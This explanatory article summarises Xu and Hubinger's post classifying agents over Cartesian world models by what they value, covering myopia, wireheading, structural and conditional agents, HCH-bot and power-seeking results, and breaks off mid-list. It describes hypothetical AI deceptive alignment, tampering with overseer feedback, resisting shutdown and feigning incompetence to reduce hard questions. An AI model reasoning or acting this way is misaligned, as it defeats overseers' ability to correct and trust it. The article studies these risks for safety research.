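# Agents over Cartesian world models: Xu and Hubinger's classification of agents by what they value

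## The agent, its environment and the four things it can value

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* is a 2021 post by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. They build a formal model of an agent acting in a world and classify agents by the part of that model they value: the state of the world, the readings of their own sensors, their own state of mind, their own actions, or the rule by which they choose those actions. They ask how these agents compare in safety, and above all which of them would have no reason to deceive their overseers, tamper with the overseers' feedback or resist shutdown. The post appeared between 10 March 2021, the date LessWrong's *Myopia* index page gives for a companion piece it cites, *Open Problems with Myopia*, and 29 September 2021, when a forum comment linked to the post.

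In this setting, an agent values something if it has a utility function that scores it. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent often cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so for each action it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest total. Valuing something in this sense does not require feelings, and a chess program that picks the move with the best estimated chance of winning fits the description.

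Safety researchers worry about capable agents of this kind because many different goals favor the same means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to collect stamps can both do more if they stay in operation, gain resources and stop anyone from changing their goals. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, works against corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by one's overseers. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe corrigibility as getting an agent to allow changes to itself, or even help with them, when it has an instrumental incentive not to. They also describe a learned system that becomes aware of the process training it. Such a system might do well on the training objective only so that its trainers keep it, while it watches for signs that training is over.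 Behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later is called deceptive alignment.

### The boundary and the model

Xu and Hubinger assume a sharp line between agent and environment, called the Cartesian boundary. Only actions cross it going out, and only observations cross it coming in. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think of himself as one of the things in it. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Every real agent does too, which Xu and Hubinger count among the problems with their approach. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar division in agents built on language models,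 where a symbolic interface joins a learned core to an engineered runtime, though that division is inside the system.

The standard mathematical model of an agent behind such a boundary is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, which is partial evidence about the new state, and a numerical reward. Its task is to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

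Xu and Hubinger remove the reward and the discount from this model and add a set of internal states for the agent. They call the result a Cartesian world model (CWM) and define it as a 7-tuple, (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute). In the list below, Δ before a set means the set of probability distributions over it.

- E is the set of environmental states.
- O is the set of observations the agent could receive.
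- I is the set of internal states the agent could be in.
- A is the set of actions open to it.
- observe: E → ΔO gives the probability of each observation in a given environmental state.
- orient: O × I → ΔI gives the probability of each new internal state, given an observation and the previous internal state.
- execute: E × A → ΔE gives the probability of each new environmental state, given the old one and an action.

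An eighth item, decide, takes an internal state and returns an action, or a probability distribution over actions. This is the agent's decision rule. It stays outside the tuple because the tuple describes the situation in which the agent has to choose. What the CWM lacks, compared with a POMDP, is any statement of what the agent is after. That comes separately, as a utility function. (Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a different construction with a similar name: Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states and a map from pairs of them to possible worlds, and they study many ways of dividing one world into agent and environment, where a CWM fixes a single division and follows it through time.)

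Xu and Hubinger define *observe* as a function of the environmental state alone, but when they describe a time step, they also include the action as an input. The list above follows the first version, which loses nothing because the new state can carry a record of the action that produced it.

A cleaning robot with a camera illustrates how these parts interact. The environmental state e covers the whole room, including the parts the camera cannot see, and there are currently crumbs beside the sofa. The internal state i is the content of the robot's memory, which includes a note about the crumbs. One time step runs as follows.

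1. The robot acts. Its decision rule takes i and returns an action a, in this case "sweep".
2. The environment changes. Suppose execute(e, a) gives a clean floor with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the brush pushes the crumbs under the sofa.
3. The robot observes. From the new state e′, observe produces a camera image o. The camera cannot see under the sofa, so the image shows a bare floor in both cases.
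4. The robot updates its internal state. From o and the old i, orient produces i′, in which the robot believes that the room is clean.

The cycle then repeats from e′ and i′. The record of step t is the 4-tuple cₜ = (e, i, a, o), which Xu and Hubinger call the context.

### Four types of consequential agent

A consequential agent chooses actions to maximize utility over some of the four components of the context. Let T be the set of components it values, which can be any selection from E, O, I and A, and let cₜ|T be the context at time t with everything else struck out. The agent maximizes the expected sum

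𝔼[ Σₜ U_T(cₜ|T, t) ], for t = 0, 1, 2, and so on without end.

Agents that value a single component fall into four types, and agents that value the decision rule itself form a separate class. The sweeping robot can belong to any of the four types. In this example, its utility function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, based only on the result of one sweep.

An environment-based robot values a clean room. Sweeping is worth 0.9 to it, because one time in ten the crumbs end up under the sofa and the room stays dirty. If it can guarantee a clean floor by moving the sofa first, it will. Most agents in the traditional literature are of this type, and Xu and Hubinger give utilitarians who place no value on themselves as a human example.

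An observation-based robot values an image that looks clean. Sweeping has the full value of 1 because the camera then shows a bare floor, no matter where the crumbs went. Taping a photograph of a spotless room over the lens has the same value, and the robot no longer has to sweep. The post's examples of observation-based agents include a game-playing program that values seeing a high score, and people who would enter the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they like.

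An internal-based robot values believing that the room is clean. Sweeping still scores 1. The photograph might also work, because images affect the robot's beliefs, but only if the robot does not remember putting it there. Writing "the room is clean" directly into memory is more reliable. Xu and Hubinger think very few natural agents are of this type. Their examples are an invented "meditation bot", which cares only about inner peace, and people who value only their own pleasure.

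An action-based robot values the act of sweeping. It scores 1 for sweeping whether the crumbs vanish or slide under the sofa, and even if the room has no crumbs. This type is rare in nature as well. The examples are "ditto bot", which wants to do whatever it did last, and deontologists, who judge an act by whether it follows a rule, not by its results.

Agents often value more than one of these four things. A utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules values both environmental states and actions. A question-answering system values different answers to different questions, so its utility function must depend on both its internal state, which holds the question, and its action, which is the answer. Xu and Hubinger also fit weakness of will into the scheme by describing a person who pursues results in some states of mind and acts out of habit in others.

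### Myopic and far-sighted agents

The second argument of the utility function, t, allows the value of a given thing to depend on time. Xu and Hubinger call an agent time-limited myopic if U_T(cₜ|T, t) = 0 whenever t is greater than 0, so that only the present step counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes such an agent as having a time discount rate of zero. An agent is far-sighted if the same thing is worth about as much at t + 1 as at t, so that the agent maximizes the total over its whole future. The values can't be exactly equal for an agent that runs forever, because without any discount the total may be infinite.

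For the definition to work, t has to count steps from the moment of choosing, not from when the agent was switched on. Otherwise a time-limited myopic agent would care about its first action and be indifferent afterwards. The environmental state in c₀ is also the one that held before the agent acted, so on a literal reading a time-limited myopic agent that values the environment has no reason to prefer one action over another. However, "Agents over Cartesian world models" describes such an agent as seeking the "largest immediate increase in expected utility", which suggests that Xu and Hubinger meant to include the first state its action brings about.

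The action-based robot shows most clearly how much the time argument matters. Suppose its owner is reaching for the off switch. The robot can sweep once more and then stop for good, or spend this step rolling out of reach and then sweep a thousand times. If it is far-sighted, the first option is worth 1 and the second about 1,000, so it rolls away. If it is time-limited myopic, the first option is worth 1 and the second 0, so it sweeps and lets the owner switch it off. Both robots value only sweeping, but the far-sighted one has acquired a reason to stay in operation, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

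Xu and Hubinger discuss two examples at opposite extremes of their classification. The paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in writing on AI risk, wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. In their version, it can affect the world only through a computer. Twitch-bot has no sensors or memory and cares only about twitching.

| | Paperclip maximizer | Twitch-bot |
|---|---|---|
| E | All ways the universe could be | All ways the universe could be |
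| O | Everything a 1080 × 1920 monitor can display | Only the empty observation |
| I | Unspecified | Only the empty state |
| A | Keystrokes and mouse actions | Twitch or do not twitch |
| observe | From the universe to the screen, for example through the news | Always the empty observation |
| orient | From the screen to an internal state, otherwise unspecified | Always the empty state |
| execute | The effect of keys and mouse on the computer | The effect of twitching on the world |
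| Utility | The number of paperclips in e, at every t | 1 for twitching at t = 0, otherwise 0 |

The paperclip maximizer is environment-based and far-sighted, since a paperclip counts the same at every time t. No computer could calculate most of its functions exactly, and Xu and Hubinger assume that a real agent would approximate them, as people do when they predict the results of their actions. Twitch-bot is action-based and time-limited myopic. Its best decision rule is to twitch every time. Its model includes an execute function for how twitching affects the universe, but that function doesn't affect its choice.

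### Wireheading

The robot that tapes a photograph over its lens and the robot that edits its own memory are both wireheading, which is AI researchers' term for gaining satisfaction by altering one's own inputs or mind. Demski and Garrabrant give the usual version of the problem, in which programmers reward an agent by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. A clever enough agent will try to take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want.

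Xu and Hubinger argue that the concept of wireheading is confused because it covers two types of agent that do different things. Internal-based agents change their internal states, and also their observations where that helps. Observation-based agents build themselves a virtual reality and typically leave their minds alone. Both are maximizing their own utility functions, so neither is making a mistake by its own standard. From their point of view, the environment-based agent is the puzzling one, because it could wirehead and does not. Xu and Hubinger also find it unreasonable either to say that twitch-bot, an action-based agent, is wireheading when it twitches or to say that it is not. They take this as a hint that the word does not describe a real category.

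Attempted remedies fit their view. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a reward-seeking agent works against each of the many ways one can try to keep it away from its reward signal. The problem disappears when the agent instead judges the expected results of its plans by its current utility function, because a plan to tamper with that function scores badly under it. This remedy changes what the agent is maximizing, while the failed ones only put obstacles in its way. The designer still has to specify the right utility function, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent that locates value in human preferences might try to change the humans. "Wireheading" is still a useful word for cases such as a designer wanting a clean room and getting a taped-over lens. It describes a gap between the designer's wishes and the agent's utility function, even though the agent's reasoning may be sound.

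### How the model compares with a POMDP

Any POMDP converts into a CWM with a utility function. The states, actions and observations carry over, and so do the probabilities for transitions and observations. The agent's internal states become belief distributions, meaning assignments of a probability to every state the world might be in, and orient becomes the Bayesian rule for revising such a distribution when a new observation arrives. The POMDP's reward function R and discount factor γ go into the utility function:

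U(e, a, t) = R(e, a) · γᵗ

Summed over time, this equals the discounted reward that the POMDP agent maximizes, so an agent is optimal in one model if and only if it is optimal in the other.

The conversion can fail in the opposite direction. An optimal POMDP agent chooses actions based on its belief distribution, and there are infinitely many possible distributions, since even with two world states the probability of one of them can be any number between 0 and 1. If a CWM gives its agent only finitely many internal states, no POMDP agent has the same form. Xu and Hubinger call this "basically a technicality", because it follows from their requirement that the two agents match in type. Under a looser notion of equivalence, each internal state might correspond to a group of belief distributions, but they leave that to future work.

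The more important difference is that Xu and Hubinger intend a CWM to capture how the agent models itself and its interactions with the world, whereas a POMDP is a problem that someone outside the agent sets for it.

### The assumption of an explicit goal

That purpose requires them to make the strong assumption that the agent contains a representation of the CWM and a utility function over it, and chooses by explicitly maximizing that function within the representation. They contrast this "mechanistic" reading with a behavioral one, in which the agent's utility function is whichever one would most simply explain what it does. The distinction matters to them because agents of different types can behave identically. They make the assumption because they expect many machine learning training procedures to produce mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a system found by an optimization process,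 such as training, that itself works by searching for options that score well on some objective.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to goal-directed tasks of many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy (its pattern of choices). More ambitious goals or better performance require a more accurate model. This is good evidence that capable agents will contain something like the observe and execute parts of a CWM, but it does not show that they also hold a utility function and search for its maximum. A 2022 LessWrong post, *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, draws the same distinction using Xu and Hubinger's four maps, with decide broken into parts. Its author argues that an agent with limited memory, in an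 environment too varied for stored responses, comes under pressure to model the world. The author does not conclude the same about goal-driven search, because the agent might get from a model to a good action by something more like a calculation.

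## Xu and Hubinger's proposal: valuing a decision rule instead of its results

Every consequential agent chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Xu and Hubinger think this is dangerous in itself, because nobody knows the causal structure of the world well enough to say what it will lead to. The owner of a cleaning robot can think of some strategies for getting a good score, such as sweeping or moving the sofa, and can check that they are harmless. But the robot searches all the strategies in its own model, and the owner may never have considered some of them, such as taping a photograph over the camera lens. To rule out every harmful strategy in advance, the owner would need to know the world's complete causal structure.

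Xu and Hubinger contrast their proposal with the act-based agents of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. An act-based agent serves its users' short-term preferences, for example by taking whichever action they would most approve of. Christiano argues that such an agent tolerates errors well, since even a crude model of people can predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them. But the agent has only as much foresight as its users. The forum post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* adds that the relevant preferences are the ones users would have about the near term if they thought for a long time. For the chess program AlphaZero, the equivalent is the move it selects after a long search, which may differ from the move it first suggests.

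Christiano uses a chess move to describe a range from narrow to broad preferences. A user can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (the bishop should survive), the result of the game, and what winning would bring, up to a fulfilling life. Xu and Hubinger regard the agents along this range as consequential agents with different degrees of time-limited myopia. They argue that even a very short-sighted one would take over the world if it could do so fast enough. They want a sharp line between agents that choose by consequences and those that do not.

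### Choosing among rules

A structural agent chooses among whole decision rules. To describe one, Xu and Hubinger add the decision rule to the CWM and call the result a CWM+S, for "plus self". If C is the agent's model of its situation, then C + decide is that model completed with one particular rule. The utility function U gives a number to each completed model, and the agent finds

decide* = argmax U(C + decide), over all functions decide: I → A.

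In internal state i, it then takes the action decide\*(i).

Suppose the cleaning robot has three internal states ("dirty", "clean" and "unsure") and two actions ("sweep" and "wait"), so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. A structural robot might give a utility of 1 to the rule "sweep if dirty or unsure, wait if clean" and 0 to the other seven. It adopts that rule and looks up its action in each state, without needing to predict where the crumbs will go.

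A structural agent could in principle value any of the four maps in the model, but it controls only decide, its decision rule. If it valued observe, orient or execute instead, all its options would score the same.

This construction leaves out what Xu and Hubinger call acausal implications. Two copies of a program on separate computers will give the same answer to the same question, although neither affects the other. A copy reasons acausally if it treats its choice as settling what both will do. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) base a theory of choice on this kind of link, which they call subjunctive dependence. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would be best. Building such links into a CWM+S is an open problem.

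### Four combinations

How an agent chooses and what it values are separate matters, so Xu and Hubinger distinguish four kinds of agent.

| | Values consequences | Values structure |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an action | Pure consequential: acts to bring about the states, observations or actions it values | Acts to change the maps in its model, for example by rewriting its source code |
| Chooses a rule | Without acausal implications, behaves like a pure consequential agent; with them, resembles updateless decision theory | Pure structural: adopts the rule it values |

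Updateless decision theory (UDT) belongs in the bottom left cell. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where an AI with access to its own source code and an input has to choose an output. In the later version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, the agent scores each complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over possible histories E.

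M(f, E) is the probability that history E happens if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The UDT agent finds the best mapping f\* before it looks at its input X, and then returns f\*(X). The structural agent follows the same procedure with a different U. In the usual UDT agent, U scores what happens in the world, so the agent will adopt a rule for seizing power if that rule has the best results. Choosing among rules therefore does not by itself make an agent safe.

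An agent that values a certain structure and chooses actions to secure it also has the usual reasons to gain control, and Xu and Hubinger expect it to take over the world unless it is time-limited myopic. They therefore place their hopes in the bottom right cell, where an agent both chooses a rule and values the rule. Whether an agent would stay in its cell is a separate question. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT to find conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

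### HCH-bot

The most developed example of a pure structural agent is HCH-bot. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's attempt to specify a person's considered judgment. A person, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Given a theorem to prove, Hugh might pass the machine three lemmas that he thinks would be enough to prove it. Copies of Hugh then split the lemmas further, until the pieces are easy enough to prove directly.

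HCH-bot reads what a user types at a terminal, keeps the last 1 Mb of it in memory, and responds with a probability distribution over strings of fewer than 1,000 characters. It values having a decision rule that gives the same answers as HCH. It does not need to contain models of people consulting models of people. Xu and Hubinger think an agent built that way would probably be more transparent but less competitive. If P is a distribution over the inputs the agent might receive, its utility function is

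U(decide) = −𝔼 [ KL(HCH(i) ‖ decide(i)) ], with i drawn from P.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. If HCH would answer "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and the bot would with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The minus sign corrects the formula in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, since an agent that maximized the original would make itself as unlike HCH as it could.

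Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that the corrected formula barely penalizes rare catastrophic actions. Suppose the bot copies HCH perfectly except that, one time in a thousand, it does something catastrophic that HCH would never do. Its penalty is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001. Reversing the two distributions inside the KL term would make the penalty infinite, but only if the bot knew exactly which actions HCH would never take. Finding a utility function that an agent can approximate without catastrophe is another open problem.

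A reader of the post asked why anyone who could compute the divergence from HCH would not simply run HCH. The answer in the comments was that the interesting case is an agent with limited resources, which has to decide where to use them to imitate HCH best.

### Approval of an action and approval of a rule

A consequential approval-seeker takes the action that will get the highest approval from a human overseer. That action might be a speech that persuades the overseer that the agent is conscious and deserves reward. This is possible only if a single action can contain a whole speech. If each action were one word, the overseer would have to see where every word was leading. People commenting on the post accept that this trade-off exists.

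A structural approval-seeker implements the decision rule that would get the highest approval. An overseer might give in to the speech on hearing it, but is unlikely to approve of a rule that prescribes it. Xu and Hubinger say that this avoids only parts of the tampering problem, since the agent might still adopt a rule that looks safe but isn't. The overseer also can't judge from a wholly independent position. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an overseer needs information about a proposal to approve it, and any information changes the overseer's state of mind. If an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, an overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't is worse at predicting its effect on other readers.

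Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed the training method that inspired this example. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and only that feedback changes the policy. If the action it carries out presses a button that adds 100 to whatever score comes back, the extra 100 goes to the action under review, which is no more likely than usual to be "press the button". On average the bonus does not favor any action, so the agent does not learn to press the button.

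They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The positions of movable blocks record its feedback, so it can raise its score by pushing the blocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. A policy-gradient agent that got approval feedback on the action it had just taken did so in 18%. With decoupling, the rate was 6%, the same as for an agent that learned from the true rewards and so had nothing to gain by tampering.

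The experiment is good evidence that the choice of what to evaluate can weaken the incentive to tamper, though its overseer was a neural network that already knew the task. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts the score of every possible query by the same amount. An agent that persuades its overseer to favor one particular action breaks that assumption. A structural approval-seeker would need more than this method provides, because its overseer would have to judge an entire decision rule.

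### Equivalence with a myopic agent

Xu and Hubinger prove that a pure structural agent behaves exactly like a consequential agent of a simple kind, one that is time-limited myopic and values its internal state and action together. Take the structural agent's best rule, decide\*, and define for the present step

U(i, a) = 1 if a = decide\*(i), and 0 otherwise,

with no utility from later steps. In state i, the agent that maximizes this function takes the action decide\*(i), just as the structural agent does. The reverse construction starts from any time-limited myopic agent that values pairs of internal state and action. That agent has some best rule, and a structural utility function that ranks this rule above all others yields the same behavior.

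No test of behavior can therefore distinguish the structural robot from one that gets 1 for sweeping when it believes the floor is dirty and values nothing that happens afterwards. Their mechanisms still differ, because the structural robot compares eight rules while the other compares two actions.

This result weakens the contrast with Christiano. The narrowest preference in his range is about the chess move itself, so an agent with only that preference already values an action in a given state regardless of its consequences. The broader preferences in his example do depend on consequences, so the objection holds for them. The distinction between structural and act-based agents is therefore sharp only when it describes how they reason.

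### The input distribution problem

The formula for HCH-bot contains the distribution P, which sets how much weight the bot gives to its performance on each possible input. Xu and Hubinger suggest basing P on the questions people are likely to ask. But what people ask depends on what they expect the system to be able to answer, much as their Google searches depend on what Google can do.

Suppose questions are either easy or hard. The agent receives no penalty on an easy question. On a hard one, it receives a penalty of 2 if it answers as competently as it can and 3 if it feigns weakness. Even its best effort is penalized because it still falls somewhat short of HCH.

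| | Half the questions are hard, whatever the agent does | Feigning cuts hard questions to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Competent rule | 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 |
| Feigning rule | 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 |

If the mix of questions is fixed, the agent scores better by answering competently. But if users stop bringing hard questions to a system that seems unable to answer them, the agent's choice of rule also changes its input distribution. Feigning incompetence can then score better, even though it makes the agent a worse imitator on every hard question it gets. With these penalties, it does so once it reduces the share of hard questions below one third.

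Xu and Hubinger attribute the problem to acausal reasoning. The problem cannot arise while C + decide treats P as fixed, but it does arise when the agent believes that its choice of rule also determines how other copies of it answer, and therefore what users have come to expect. They think the direct damage is a loss of capability, but they worry more that the same pattern of reasoning could lead to deceptive alignment.

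One way to avoid this is to score a rule by its worst result on any input. Competence then scores −2 and feigning −3, however rare hard questions become. But the agent then gains nothing by doing better on any input except the worst one.

### Conditional agents

Xu and Hubinger prefer a different remedy, the conditional agent. Its conditional utility function takes in a state or observation and returns another utility function, called the base utility function. The agent uses its internal state to work out the most probable value of whatever it conditions on, then maximizes the base utility function for that value. Imprinting-bot, one of their examples, tries to imitate the first thing it sees, like a duckling. A value learner infers what a person wants by watching them and adopts that as its goal. An agent can also condition on its model of how the world works. If Alice values arrangements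 of a three-dimensional world and learns that there are four dimensions, she can switch to a base utility function suited to a four-dimensional world.

HCH-bot has two conditional versions, both applied to state i at the present step. The first scores an action a by log HCH(i)(a), the logarithm of the probability that HCH would take it. The second scores a decision rule by −KL(HCH(i) ‖ decide(i)). Both signs are again corrected here, because the original formulas reward unlikely actions in the first case and divergence from HCH in the second. Even with the corrected sign, the first version makes the agent always give HCH's most likely answer, whereas HCH itself might vary its answers.

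Neither formula contains P. Suppose a hard question has arrived. The conditional agent compares −2 for a competent answer with −3 for a feigned one, and answers competently. It ignores how many hard questions feigning would have prevented, because this one has already arrived. A UDT agent instead picks the best mapping from observations to actions "as estimated by its prior beliefs" (*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum). Under those beliefs, feigning is worth −0.3 and competence −1.0, so the UDT agent feigns weakness even after the hard question has arrived.

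The remedy works best when the agent conditions on its own internal state. An agent that conditions on the environment has to infer from its internal state which environment it is in, and Xu and Hubinger warn that any such inference reintroduces the input distribution problem.

Xu and Hubinger also raise a mathematical difficulty with their proposal. Leaving time aside, the conditional utility function has the type I → (A → ℝ), meaning that it takes an internal state and returns a function that scores actions. An ordinary consequential utility function over internal states and actions has the type I × A → ℝ. The two are equivalent. Both assign −2 to the pair (hard question, competent answer) and −3 to (hard question, feigned answer), so these values don't distinguish the two kinds of agent. The agent feigns if it averages over the inputs it might have received and believes that its rule affects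 them, but it answers competently if it takes the present input as given. Any gain in safety must therefore come from how the agent reasons about its input.

Xu and Hubinger say that they "remain confused" about what this implies. They tentatively propose a rule they call dogmatism of conditioning, which requires the agent to assign probability one to whatever it conditions on. They compare this to classical Bayesian reasoning, which treats an observation as certain once made. They contrast it with Abram Demski's proposal that a system should be able to keep learning at every level, because any level might be corrupt. Xu and Hubinger fear that an agent will influence any input it can, so they want it to regard the input as fixed. This conflicts with Demski's aim when the input is wrong, because a dogmatic agent cannot doubt it.

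### Uncertainty upstream of utility

Xu and Hubinger propose this remedy because they suspect, more generally, that problems arise when an agent is uncertain about something "upstream" of the utility it will receive. They admit that the word is unclear and relate it to Yudkowsky and Soares's subjunctive dependence. Historical uncertainty is about which input the agent would receive, and it leads to the input distribution problem. Consequential uncertainty is about how much utility an action will bring, and they expect it to lead to power-seeking. An agent with neither kind of uncertainty would maximize utility directly instead of expected utility. It would still have logical uncertainty about what it is going to do, as any agent must before it decides.

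Twitch-bot, which values only twitching now, has no reason to seize power because its utility does not depend on later events. Certainty alone cannot explain this, since a paperclip maximizer that knew exactly what every action would lead to would still seize power if that led to the most paperclips.

The conditional agent reduces historical uncertainty by acting only on the most probable possibility. Xu and Hubinger concede that the agent may still have some logical influence over which possibility is most probable. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions a similar technique, and a commenter on it objected that the technique doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, because the agent would then act on that possibility.

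A conditional HCH-bot that takes its question as given is still uncertain about HCH's answer. Its model of people is imperfect, so it might assign probability 0.6 to HCH answering "yes" and 0.4 to "no". Its utility depends on which answer HCH would give, so this uncertainty is upstream too. Xu and Hubinger hope that the agent will not think of itself as having logical control over how people respond to questions, but they have no principled way to separate this harmless ignorance about the world from the kinds of uncertainty they want to remove.

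## Whether an agent that ignores consequences would be safe

Twitch-bot and the conditional HCH-bot are both consequence-blind, meaning their objectives score an action or a decision rule, not its consequences. The hope is that such an agent has no reason to gather resources, deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. The best formal support is a proof by the alignment researcher Alex Turner that instrumental convergence depends on what a utility function scores. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2021) cites this proof as a reason to think an agent with an objective over its own actions will not try to acquire more computing power.

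### Turner's result

To illustrate the result, a robot might first choose whether to stop or continue. It then chooses twice between red and green. After each color choice, a lamp lights up in that color, unless the robot chose to stop, in which case the lamp stays dark.

Suppose the robot's utility function scores only what it observes. If the robot stops, the only possible history is one in which the lamp is dark both times. If it continues, there are four possible histories: red–red, red–green, green–red and green–green. If all five histories have different utilities, there are 5! = 120 ways to rank them. The dark history ranks first in 24 of these, so continuing is best in the other 96, or 4/5. The utility function doesn't reward staying on for its own sake, but the history it scores highest is probably one that the robot can reach only by staying on.

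The utility function could also depend on the robot's actions. A robot that has stopped can still choose red or green, and the function can value these choices differently even though the lamp never lights. Stopping then leaves four possible histories, as many as continuing does. For every utility function that favors continuing, another with the values of the two groups of histories swapped favors stopping by the same margin. The share that favors continuing is therefore 1/2, and there is no longer any instrumental convergence.

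Turner proves this for deterministic environments and expects much the same in stochastic ones. He also finds a weaker form of convergence for utility functions that score one state at a time, as ordinary reward functions do. The lamp example also illustrates this weaker convergence if the robot cares only about the final color.

| What the utility function scores | Outcomes after stopping | Outcomes after continuing | Share of rankings that favor continuing |
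|---|---|---|---|
| The last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| All actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| All actions and observations, with no choices after stopping | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

The bottom row departs from Turner's setup, in which an agent "dies" only in the sense that its actions no longer affect what it observes. A robot without power makes no choices at all, and without those ineffective choices the two sides are unequal again. The result is therefore better support for the claim that an agent will not gather resources than for the claim that it will accept shutdown, because the agent keeps acting whether or not it gathers resources.

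A commenter on Turner's proof described a parallel in chess. An engine scored positions at random and played against itself at different search depths, and the deeper search consistently won. It favored moves that gave its pieces more mobility, because a branch with more positions was more likely to contain the highest random score. An engine that looked only at the position right after its own move would not have this preference.

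### Typical utility functions and chosen ones

Turner's result covers typical utility functions, but a typical utility function over actions is useless because the best behavior under it looks like random twitching. Designers will choose a particular function, and Turner's result doesn't rule out their choosing one that rewards survival. The far-sighted robot had such a function, since it valued only sweeping and rolled away from its off switch so that it could keep sweeping.

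Xu and Hubinger make the same point about approval. An agent that picks the sequence of actions with the highest total approval will avoid shutdown, because it could collect no more approval once shut down. They add that a structural agent has the same problem if the decision rule with the highest utility is far-sighted, and that a conditional agent with a far-sighted base utility function will act to preserve that function. They conclude that safe agents may have to be myopic. Turner's theorem does not apply to a time-limited myopic approval-seeker, since such an agent places no value now on later approval.

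Other researchers doubt how much follows from theorems of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not establish a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a significant existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but points out that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the tendency does not help predict what it will do. These doubts also weaken the case for action-based agents, which treats an even count of possible utility functions as evidence that real systems will not seek power.

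In May 2023 Turner added a warning to his proof. He still considered it correct, but almost irrelevant to alignment in practice, because it treats reward as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward mostly serves to update the network, and the resulting network does not necessarily value reward or behave optimally. Rewarding a system for its actions therefore does not guarantee that it will have a utility function over actions.

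### The button problem

Even an agent that really is time-limited myopic may give up reward now for more reward later. Xu and Hubinger show this with an example in their companion post, titled *Open Problems in Myopia* on Xu's blog. An agent can press a button for +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next, or it can refrain. Refraining stands for deception, because a deceptive agent also gives up immediate reward for a larger later one. Xu and Hubinger therefore want an agent that reliably presses the button.

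A time-limited myopic agent ignores the −10 and presses. (The training method in *MONA* (2025) similarly optimizes each action for its own reward only, to prevent cheating that takes several steps.) But the agent may reason that its predecessor in the last episode was just like it and made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor also refrained, and it gets 0. So it refrains, although it cares only about the current episode. This kind of acausal reasoning is called superrationality. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what its action causes. Its predecessor's choice is already in the past, so it presses.

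Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In another version of the problem, pressing gives −10 to every agent in a time step after the thousandth. An agent that assigns probability p to being in one of those steps values pressing at 1 − 10p, so it won't press if p is above 10%. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell training from deployment may behave deceptively because what it could gain if it is in deployment outweighs what it would lose if it is in training.

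A prisoner's dilemma between two myopic players shows the effect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is then better whether the other player cooperates (1 rather than 0.5) or defects (0.5 rather than −1), so both players cooperate, though neither cares about the other or about the future.

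The third problem involves two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. STOP seems the better choice for an agent that finds itself existing, but the agent might be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, pressing DEFERENCE improves its chances of existing. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed system could reason this way and defer to the values of its earlier versions.

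They suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would

- always defect against copies of itself;
- cheat on any bargain that depends on such reasoning, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
- never be uncertain about which agent it is;
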